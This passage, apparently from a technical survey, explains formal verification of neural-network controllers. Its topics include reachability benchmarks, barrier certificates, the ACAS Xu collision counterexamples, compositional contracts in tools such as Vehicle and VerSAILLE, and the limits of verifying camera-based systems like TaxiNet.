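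*Times are for successful proofs. The cart that reaches a goal is the version with sigmoid neurons. Results from Akinwande and colleagues and from Sasaki and colleagues.*

Akinwande and colleagues count 12 problems, including a second version of the cart that reaches a goal. Eight have specifications that hold in discrete time, and CLIPPER proved six of those. For the other four problems, it computed reachable sets, which measures its speed but does not prove safety. In the team's own tests, CORA, the next best tool, completed eight of the 12 problems.

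CLIPPER describes its results as boxes, while CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate with the set. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that this is why CORA beat CLIPPER on the steering and obstacle problems. But the computation CORA needs grows faster with the number of state variables, and in discrete time it failed on the six-variable attitude problem, which CLIPPER solved.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks, because most of the overestimate came from the physics and splitting a state variable always looked more useful. In the steering problem, only seven of the 500 neurons could change sign during the first pass. This may not be true of larger networks. The ARCH-COMP controllers have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than many networks that tools can analyse in isolation.

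Results worsen as the number of variables or steps grows. To prove the quadrotor's property, CROWN-Reach divided the initial states into 1,024 boxes. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only when the range of each uncertain variable was a hundredth of its original width. In another benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, which takes 500 control steps of 0.02 seconds each. Only CORA proved this property, after shrinking each initial range to 40% of its original width.

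No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although it has only four variables and linear physics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear specification, in which the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. They reused the previous year's benchmarks, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before, although JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

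Results on the obstacle problem suggest that the way a controller is trained can make it much easier to prove safe. Verification with CORA took almost seven minutes for a controller trained in the ordinary way, but about two seconds for one whose training accounted for whole sets of nearby states.

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof for 50 steps does not rule out a failure at step 51, but a reachable-set calculation can occasionally cover all future steps. If a new box lies entirely inside an earlier one, the system can never leave the boxes already computed. In the one-variable example, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 lies inside the original range from −1 to 1, so the state always stays within the original range.

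A barrier certificate covers unlimited time without following the system step by step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, N(x))) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is at most 0, and no step can take it to a state where B is positive, so it never becomes unsafe. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, like the ones used for circuits. In continuous time, the third condition can instead require B to be decreasing wherever it equals 0, so the state cannot cross the barrier.

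Suppose a state in the one-variable example is unsafe if it is at least 2 or at most −2. The function B(x) = x² − 1 is at most 0 for every initial state and at least 3 for every unsafe state. The next state is 0.5x, and B(0.5x) = 0.25x² − 1, which is at most −0.75 whenever x² is at most 1. All three conditions therefore hold.

Each condition concerns at most one step, so overestimates can't accumulate. But the third condition must hold for every state with B(x) ≤ 0, including states the system never enters, and the dependency problem still affects tools that check it. Here, a bound of −1.5 to 1.5 on the next state would be too loose to confirm the third condition.

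Finding B is usually the harder task. Engineers can choose a polynomial and solve for its coefficients, or train a second neural network to serve as B. A verifier then checks the conditions, and any counterexample becomes new training data. If the search fails, the system may still be safe. A certificate also doesn't show that the system makes progress, since a robot that never moves avoids every obstacle without reaching its goal.

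### Collisions in ACAS Xu

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. Developers had proposed these networks to replace a lookup table about a thousand times larger. Every second, one of the 45 networks advises the aircraft to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system selects the network based on the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

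Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system: its sensors are perfect, its own aircraft follows all advice immediately and exactly, and the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. It counts as a near collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

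Instead of following all possible encounters forwards, Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They also changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to the nearest values on a grid before it runs a network. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide all the collision states into small pieces. The first grid gave 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each piece, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because a turn at a fixed rate changes the positions and velocities linearly.
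3. Run the networks on every grid cell that overlaps these earlier states, and discard the cells where they would have given different advice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no earlier states remain, the piece is safe. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the method has found an encounter that leads to a collision.
5. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, make the grid finer and try again.

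The method only has to run the networks and needs no bounds on their outputs, so their size and structure hardly matter. It would be impractical for a network with many inputs because there would be too many grid cells.

It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred in the original system. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail:

- A slow aircraft, flying at 140 feet per second, meets an intruder flying at 1,113. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range and keeps turning the aircraft, but they still pass within 309 feet of each other. A longer range might have prevented this.
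- An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The slower aircraft is already moving away from its path, but the system turns it back for almost a minute, until they are 254 feet apart. Without the system there would have been no collision.
- Two fast aircraft start at different altitudes. The system keeps advising a right turn, and they come within 499 feet of each other just as they reach the same altitude. They could apparently have avoided this if the system had stopped the turn a few seconds earlier.
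- An intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. Late in the 159-second encounter, the advice switches from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, so the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause of the collision.

The properties proved about individual networks did not rule out these encounters. The property about an intruder straight ahead doesn't apply to the first three, because the intruder is never straight ahead. Even when a property does apply, it covers only one piece of advice. In the first encounter, the system advises a turn every second from the moment the intruder is in range. Each piece of advice looks sensible, but the aircraft is too slow to escape.

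Random simulation is also a poor way to find such encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per batch. For aircraft that start at different altitudes, they found about one collision in 21 million simulations. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

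Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounding, not to the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second could fly through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. They note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

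### The model of the machine

Closed-loop proofs depend on f, the description of the physics, and small changes to it can reverse the result. In the single pendulum benchmark, the angle has to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three ARCH-COMP tools proved this for a controller that reads the state every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as responding continuously and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also found a violation in their discrete version.

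The first model most closely matches how a computer would control a real pendulum. But if such small timing differences change the result, the controller has almost no margin for error, and the proof gives little reason to trust it on a real pendulum.

The discrete model of the cart on a spring has a more obvious error. All four ARCH-COMP tools proved that the cart reaches its goal in continuous time, but the discrete version misses the goal. It uses Euler's method, which assumes that the speed and acceleration at the start of each step stay constant until the next one. For a frictionless spring with half-second steps, this widens the swing by about 12% at every step, ignoring the controller's small effect. After ten steps the swing is about three times as wide as it should be, so even a valid proof about the discrete version would be about a physically impossible cart.

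Safety results also depend on assumptions about people. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, the controller advises a pilot to climb or descend, and most advice allows a range of accelerations. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the range, but found a collision if the pilot always makes the worst choice.

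Engineers can allow for some of these errors by adding an unknown disturbance w to the model:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(x(t)), w(t))

The proof then covers every disturbance up to a chosen size, but only measurements of the real machine can justify that size. Allowing larger disturbances makes the reachable sets grow faster, so the proof is more likely to fail. Among the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, only the steering problem includes such an error term, and it changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.0001.

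## How can a proof about a network be used inside a proof about the whole system?

The ARCH-COMP tools analyse a network and the physics of its machine together, step by step, so most of their proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. Engineers can avoid this limit by writing a contract C that states what the rest of the system needs from its controller. They then need two proofs:

- System proof: for every controller f, if f satisfies C, the system steered by f is safe.
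- Network proof: the network N satisfies C.

It follows that the system steered by N is safe. The contract serves the same purpose as an ISA between a compiler and a processor. The network proof doesn't depend on how the machine moves. Because the system proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, developers who retrain the network have to repeat only the network proof. As with an ISA, if both proofs use the same contract, a badly chosen one can't make the conclusion false.

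### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, illustrate the method with a problem that Moore, one of the builders of the CLI stack, published with two colleagues in 1990. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide. At each step, the speed of the crosswind changes by at most 1 metre per step. A sensor measures the car's position relative to the centre of the road, with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and changes the car's sideways speed by N(x, y). The contract is:

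if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

This is enough to keep the car on the road. Suppose the car is at position p and was at q one step earlier. Without the controller or the wind, it would move by p − q again and reach 2p − q. The controller shifts this by N(x, y), and the wind shifts it by at most 1. Sensor errors can make 2x − y differ from 2p − q by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. The next reading is below 3.25, so the contract applies again.

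By induction, a car whose first two positions are on the road never leaves it. The verifier only has to check the network once, over a square of possible readings. The output y − 2x would satisfy the contract exactly, but the contract still holds if training moves the output by less than 1.25 in either direction, perhaps to give a smoother ride.

### The embedding gap

The contract is in metres, but the network usually receives scaled numbers, because networks learn better when their inputs lie in a small standard range. In this example, the car's software converts a reading x into (x + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. The verifier sees only the scaled inputs u and v. For these, the contract becomes:

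if u and v lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then |N(u, v) + 16u − 8v − 4| < 1.25

The argument therefore also needs a proof that any network satisfying the scaled contract will satisfy the contract in metres when connected to the scaling code. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to prove this link the "embedding gap" (*Vehicle*, 2024). Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code. A proof assistant can, but a person would have to write out the scaled contract by hand, and for an image network it may involve tens of thousands of inputs. Developers have usually written the specification three times, for training, the verifier and the proof assistant, and checked informally that the versions agree.

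A mistake in this translation can make both proofs useless. Suppose the engineer who writes the verifier's query assumes that the software divides readings by 4, which gives a range from −1 to 1. The network computes N(u, v) = 4v − 8u. Under the engineer's assumption this equals y − 2x, so the verifier correctly proves the contract. But the real software uses (x + 4)/8. When the car is in the centre of the road and moving straight ahead, both inputs are 0.5, and the network outputs −2 instead of 0. One step later the car is 2 metres to one side. The inputs are now 0.25 and 0.5, for which the output is 0, so the car keeps its sideways speed. After the next step it is 4 metres from the centre and off the road, even though there was no wind and the sensor was perfect.

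Some quantities have no natural scaled form. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "no" or "yes" input, encoded as 0 or 1. Listing the two values separately requires much more computation when there are many such inputs, so developers usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a meaningless counterexample at a value such as 0.97, which is neither "no" nor "yes".

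### One specification for every tool

Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler that closes this gap for contracts like the car's. An engineer writes the contract once, in metres, together with the scaling formula. The compiler then produces versions for three kinds of tool:

- For training, it produces a loss function that measures how badly the network violates the contract. Reducing this number makes the network more likely to satisfy the contract but does not guarantee it.
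- For verification, it rewrites the contract in terms of the scaled inputs and passes it to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.
- For the system proof, it writes a file for a proof assistant. The file declares the network as an unknown function and states the contract as an axiom or assumption.

The network stays outside the proof assistant because proof assistants handle large networks poorly. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one by 2025 had a few hundred neurons.

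Early versions of Vehicle supported only the proof assistant Agda. The 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, a commercial system that banks use, and the team proved the crosswind theorem in all four. Supporting each new one took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 64,000 for the parts that handle training and verification. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone replaces the network after Marabou has checked it. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions do not yet do this.

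The axiom is only as reliable as the tools behind it, so the trusted base includes Marabou and Vehicle's compiler. The team has used Agda to prove that the translations for training and verification preserve the contract's meaning. The argument for the translation to proof assistants is shorter and on paper, and it covers the translation into an intermediate language but not the final step of writing the file.

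The files printed in the 2026 paper show why that step matters. The Agda version scales a reading as (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq version has x + 4/8, which only adds 0.5 to the reading. The printed text may just be missing a pair of brackets. If the compiler produced that expression, the axiom in Rocq would describe inputs on a different scale from those Marabou checked, and Rocq could not detect the difference.

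### Dosing an antibiotic

The paper's main case study is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network sets each dose based on the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit L.

A standard equation describes how a single dose D changes the concentration over time:

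C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The system proof assumes that the device waits at least until the peak before giving another dose. The effect of every earlier dose is then falling, so the total cannot exceed the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose. The contract requires this sum to be at most L.

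The peak is a fixed multiple of the dose, so the contract is linear and Marabou can check it. With the parameters in the exported file, each unit of dose adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration. The limit is 30, so at a concentration of 20 the network may give at most about 240 units. Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle to train a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou verified it. The system proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq and covers any number of doses and every moment between them. They believe it is the first such result for a continuous system in a general-purpose proof assistant.

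The system proof holds for any positive, unequal values of kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou checked the network only for specific values, so a patient who absorbs the drug differently needs a new check. The equation also treats the whole body as a single volume of blood. The theorem rules out only an overdose, so a device that gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

The two proofs also do not quite match, because the printed axioms do not quite imply the condition that the theorem needs. The team had to adapt the contract because of the way Marabou handles strict inequalities. In the exported file, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the contract requires only that the dose be below 0.001. The file also requires every dose to be above 0, so a dose given when the concentration is exactly at the limit would push it over, by at most about 0.00004, which would not harm a patient.

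### Contracts from existing safety proofs

Engineers had to work out the contracts for the car and the dosing device by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method called VerSAILLE that derives contracts from existing safety proofs instead. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that interact with physical processes described by differential equations. Researchers have used it to prove the safety of *control envelopes*, which specify all the actions a controller may take in each state without choosing among them.

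In a cruise-control example, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking, and it allows other accelerations only when they leave enough room to brake later. An existing tool turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions. VerSAILLE's contract requires the network's action to satisfy this formula in every state that meets the envelope's invariant. If the network satisfies the contract, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the system with the network in control, for an unlimited time.

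These contracts are harder to check than the crosswind contract because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while most network verifiers handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore added an algorithm called Mosaic, which bounds each curve with straight lines, divides the inputs into regions, and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. Because the lines are inexact, a counterexample may be false, so Mosaic finds the region around it where the network is linear and uses a solver to check the original condition there exactly.

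For cruise control, the tool proved the network safe or listed all counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. The largest case study concerned networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each has 270 ReLU neurons, and the system selects one based on its previous advice. The analysis covered intruders in level flight:

| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
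|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | None |
| Six kinds of advice to climb or descend | Unsafe | 3.7–5.5 hours each | 5,259–49,428 each |

In one unsafe encounter, the system first advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then reverses to a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. Teuber and colleagues analysed these networks as they were, whereas Bak and Tran obtained their proof for the horizontal ACAS Xu system only after rounding its networks' inputs. The two safety results from Teuber and colleagues exclude the advice "clear of conflict", and when the intruder could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks with those results.

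The third case study was an airship steered through changing winds. Its controller performed very well in tests but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

Teuber and colleagues produced the system proof and the network proof with separate programs, then combined them with a mathematical argument on paper. Daggitt and colleagues, whose team includes Teuber, point out that no program checked that the two proofs used the same contract. Vehicle generates both versions of the contract from one text, but it is limited to linear contracts because it cannot yet use Mosaic. Combining Vehicle with Mosaic would remove both limitations.

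### Certificates from network verifiers

Both methods rely on a network verifier's result that a contract holds, and the 2026 competition showed that such results can be wrong. Network verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, so proving them correct is impractical. Instead, a verifier can produce a certificate with each result, as rIC3 does for hardware, and a much simpler program can check the certificate.

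For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), splitting the range at x = 0 proved that y is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. When x is positive, for example, the assumption y > 1 contradicts y = x and x ≤ 1. The certificate for this proof records the split and, for each case, the inequalities to combine and the numbers to multiply them by. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole range and does the arithmetic, without searching for a proof.

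Marabou can produce such certificates. Its original checker was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic, so it could make errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and has a formally verified core, although the whole program is not yet verified. Exact arithmetic makes checking slower, so an earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offers several checking modes that trade reliability against the size of problem it can handle.

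Vehicle does not use these certificates yet. If it did, a proof assistant could check the network proof, so the contract would no longer be an axiom and Marabou would no longer be part of the trusted base.

### The case for better languages

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the languages connecting verification tools increasingly hold verification back, because researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard format for verifiers. At the time of their paper, neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX, the standard format for the networks themselves, precisely defined what its contents mean. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that a tool reads or writes the format correctly.

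They identify five things a verification tool should provide and find that no tool provides them all:

| | Vehicle | CAISAR | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with a precise meaning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Translation between physical and scaled quantities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Support for the arithmetic of the deployed network | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof certificates | No | No | Yes | No |
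| Training from the specification | Yes | No | No | No |

*Assessment by Cordeiro and colleagues in 2025. "Yes" can mean partial support.*

Unlike Vehicle, CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA-List, is designed as a single entry point to many verifiers, none of which handles every problem well (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, *CAISAR*, 2022). Users write specifications in WhyML, a language from conventional program verification, and CAISAR can divide the work among several tools. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) compares this with the history of software verification, in which large platforms came to break complicated properties into simpler ones for existing solvers. CAISAR gives access to far more verifiers than Vehicle, but it cannot export a contract to a proof assistant, so it does not help with the system proof.

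Cordeiro and colleagues describe an ideal solution in which one language is used to train networks, state their properties and prove them. They consider this unrealistic in the short term because developers already depend on existing tools, so they propose keeping those tools and formally defining the interfaces between them, with certificates where possible.

The scaling example supports their argument, since both proofs were correct and only the connection between them was wrong. But a better language would not have made the six unsafe collision-avoidance networks safe, and it does not make verifiers more powerful. Vehicle rejects any contract that Marabou cannot handle. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a suitable specification, which makes it hard to apply to networks that process images or language.

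## What can be shown when the network interprets images?

Vehicle and similar tools need a contract that refers to the network's inputs, and nobody knows how to write a complete one for camera images. In a closed loop, the camera sits between the machine's state and the network:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(c(x(t), e(t))))

Here c is the camera and e(t) is everything besides the machine's state that affects the picture, such as the weather and the time of day. A safety proof has to cover every image the camera could record in each state, and no formula describes this set of images. If an aircraft is 2 metres left of a runway's centreline, the set includes images of the runway at noon and at dusk, wet and dry, with and without the aircraft's shadow.

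### TaxiNet

Researchers have tried several ways round this problem on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A camera on the wing takes a picture, and the network uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and the angle θ between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller then computes a steering angle, for example −0.74p − 0.44θ. The studies use different versions of the network, so a result about one does not apply to the others.

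| Approach | What replaces a definition of the images | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned image generator | The images the generator can produce | Proof about a stand-in for the camera |
| Measured error rates | A set of test images | Probability calculated from test data |
| Perception contract | Limits on the network's errors | Proof about the system, if the network respects the limits |
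| Falsification | A simulator and a list of conditions to vary | Tests |

None of these approaches has produced a proof that a real aircraft with a real camera stays on the runway.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces images. They trained it against a second network, which learned to distinguish generated images from those in the training data. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation in the images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

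The training data consisted of 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane, all taken along the same 200 metres of runway. Katz and colleagues reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the input format of their small version of TaxiNet. Connecting the generator to TaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for closed-loop methods to handle. The team divided the aircraft's possible states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could enter next.

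The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway for every start except those near the edge and pointing outwards, where the result was inconclusive. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only images the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, the team computed the distance from each training picture to the nearest image the generator could make. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the line at the runway's edge. But this comparison can't reveal anything missing from the training pictures, and the team left other weather conditions and times of day for future work. They also narrowed the range of the two additional inputs because values near its limits often produced images with visible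 defects.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) analysed the same taxiing system more precisely by combining the networks with the physics and treating two control steps as one problem. This reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240. They also analysed a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s, and divided these states into 10,000 cells.

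Analysing one step at a time proved none of the cells safe, not even for a car 60 metres from the obstacle and almost at rest. Each cell covers 0.6 metres, but at 0.3 m/s the car moves only 1.5 cm in a control step of 0.05 seconds. If the car starts at the near edge of its cell, it enters the next one, and the analysis then allows for it being anywhere in that cell, including the near edge. Although the car has barely moved after about a hundred steps, the computed set of possible positions has reached the obstacle.

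Combining three steps proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found collisions starting from another 3,463, which left 3,868 undecided. Cai and colleagues found that safety was much easier to prove when the controller ran ten times a second instead of twenty. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the slower controller had 1.7% more unsafe cells.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett determined whether each cell was safe at the original rate, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. They proved 6,536 cells safe, more than half of them with the help of a backward analysis from the collisions, and found collisions from the other 3,464. Most of those collisions are unavoidable whatever the network does, because in about 32% of all starting states the car is too close to stop in time, even with the strongest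 braking in the model, 7.93 m/s². At 30 m/s, a car braking that hard needs almost 57 metres to stop.

This complete result relies on a generator that imitates the camera poorly. Its images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to pictures not used in training, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different generator, called a world model, with additional inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting, so that a range of inputs corresponds to a known range of conditions. The world model scored 0.713 with a fourteenth of the parameters, and a version for colour images scored 0.823.

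With the colour version, the researchers have proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions from 3,498. They have not yet analysed most of the rest. They also had to replace the perception network, because the original uses attention, an operation from transformers that is hard to bound. In about ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the replacement but only 10 with the original. The replacement is less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the original.

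The images in both braking studies depict a simulated road. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their image generator to the camera it replaces, and Cai and colleagues warn that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

### Turning errors into probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left both the camera and the network out of their model and kept only a record of how often the network is wrong. They used a larger version of TaxiNet, with 24 layers and colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. After running it on 11,108 pictures with known positions, they sorted the distances into five ranges and the headings into three. The results for heading were:

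| Actual heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 pictures) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 pictures) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 pictures) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The team treated these percentages as probabilities and combined them with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each transition depends only on the current state. The model checker PRISM can then calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

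When the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, the controller has a 61% probability of correctly continuing straight, 27% of turning right and 12% of turning left, across all combinations of errors in distance and heading. After an unnecessary right turn, the probability that the aircraft turns right again and exceeds the permitted angle is 3.7%. In the model, the probability that the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle within two decisions is therefore about 1%.

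PRISM analyses 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, because the model's size doesn't depend on the network's. But the percentages are only estimates. The team also computed confidence intervals, but could do so for only four steps within two hours. They left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never reported that an aircraft on the far right was on the left, but with only 629 pictures from that position, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

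Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check on the network's internal values. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after too many failures in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed, and among these the network's accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated risk of an accident fell, and the calculated risk of aborting was very small. But the model assumes that each new picture has the same chance of passing, regardless of whether the previous one passed. If glare makes one picture fail, the next will probably fail too, so the real system may abort more often than calculated.

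The calculation assumes that the test pictures are representative and that conditions do not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate results for bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet gave the right answer for 964 bright pictures and reported the aircraft as turned to one side for 44. For dark pictures, the numbers were 499 and 621. A calculation based on bright pictures would therefore greatly underestimate the risk at dusk.

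The study models each set of conditions, or scenario, separately. It then looks for a requirement on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible positions at the start of a scenario. When any scenario starts with this requirement met, the probability of failure during it must stay below a chosen limit, and the requirement must be met again at the end. The scenarios can then follow one another in any order. This removes the assumption that conditions never change, but each scenario still needs its own representative pictures.

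### Deriving the requirement from safety

Sayan Mitra and his colleagues introduced perception contracts, which limit a network's errors according to what the rest of the system can tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a contract as a map M that assigns a set of acceptable estimates to each state. To be useful in a safety proof, it has to meet two conditions:

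1. In every state x of a safe region R, and under a chosen range of environmental conditions, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
2. If every estimate lies in M(x), the system never leaves R.

Suppose a controller corrects an aircraft's position by half the estimated distance from the centreline. If the true position is p and the estimate is y, the next position is p − y/2. On a runway that extends 10 metres to each side, the aircraft stays on the runway if

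2p − 20 ≤ y ≤ 2p + 20

This inequality defines the contract. At the centre, where p = 0, any estimate from −20 to 20 metres is acceptable. At the right edge, where p = 10, any estimate from 0 to 40 metres is acceptable, so the network mainly has to identify the correct side. Engineers can derive these limits and prove the second condition without using any images.

The first condition still refers to all images the camera could record, but in practice researchers rely on samples, which can leave a gap in the safety argument. Suppose the network satisfies the contract on 99.9% of images. An aircraft that takes 20 pictures a second takes 600 in half a minute, so one of them may well lead to an estimate outside the contract, and the proof then no longer applies. Păsăreanu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method from Mitra's group, whose probabilistic guarantee about perception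 does not give a probability that the whole system is safe.

Contracts still make the remaining assumption clearer, because testers know which errors matter and where. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane-keeping cars and for automatic landing, the subject of *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023). They could then prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane if the network's estimates satisfy the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also uses contracts in reverse, working from the network's estimate to the states that could have produced it, and then applies a measure of risk to those states.

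### Searching for failures

Falsification looks for a violation of the specification and proves nothing if it finds none. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, applied it to an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres from any obstacle. Searching all possible images would be hopeless, so they narrowed the search:

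1. Simulate the car with an imaginary detector that is always right, and again with one that is always wrong.
2. Keep the situations in which the car is safe with the first detector but not with the second. In all others, this comparison gives no reason to blame the detector.
3. Search images of the remaining situations for errors by the real detector.
4. Simulate the whole system with those errors to see whether the car gets too close.

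The last step matters because many errors are harmless. If no error leads to a violation, the tool adjusts the set of situations and repeats the search until it runs out of time.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presented a toolkit for this kind of testing. Engineers can describe the test situations in Scenic, a language that assigns ranges and probabilities to the features of a scene. VerifAI chooses values for those features, runs a simulator and gives each run a score that is positive if the system met its specification and negative if it did not. For example, if an aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a run in which it strays as far as 4 metres scores −2.5. Search algorithms can use the scores to choose conditions more likely to cause a failure.

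In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to test TaxiNet in X-Plane. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Within ten seconds, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then stay there until the end of the 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, but they found several causes:

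- In the early morning, the light was too dim.
- About 1,450 metres along, another runway crossed this one and hid its markings. The aircraft veered off completely.
- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. When the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

When the failures were rerun with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network and not the controller.

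Fremont and colleagues next retrained the network on new pictures from a wide variety of conditions, without increasing the number of training pictures:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
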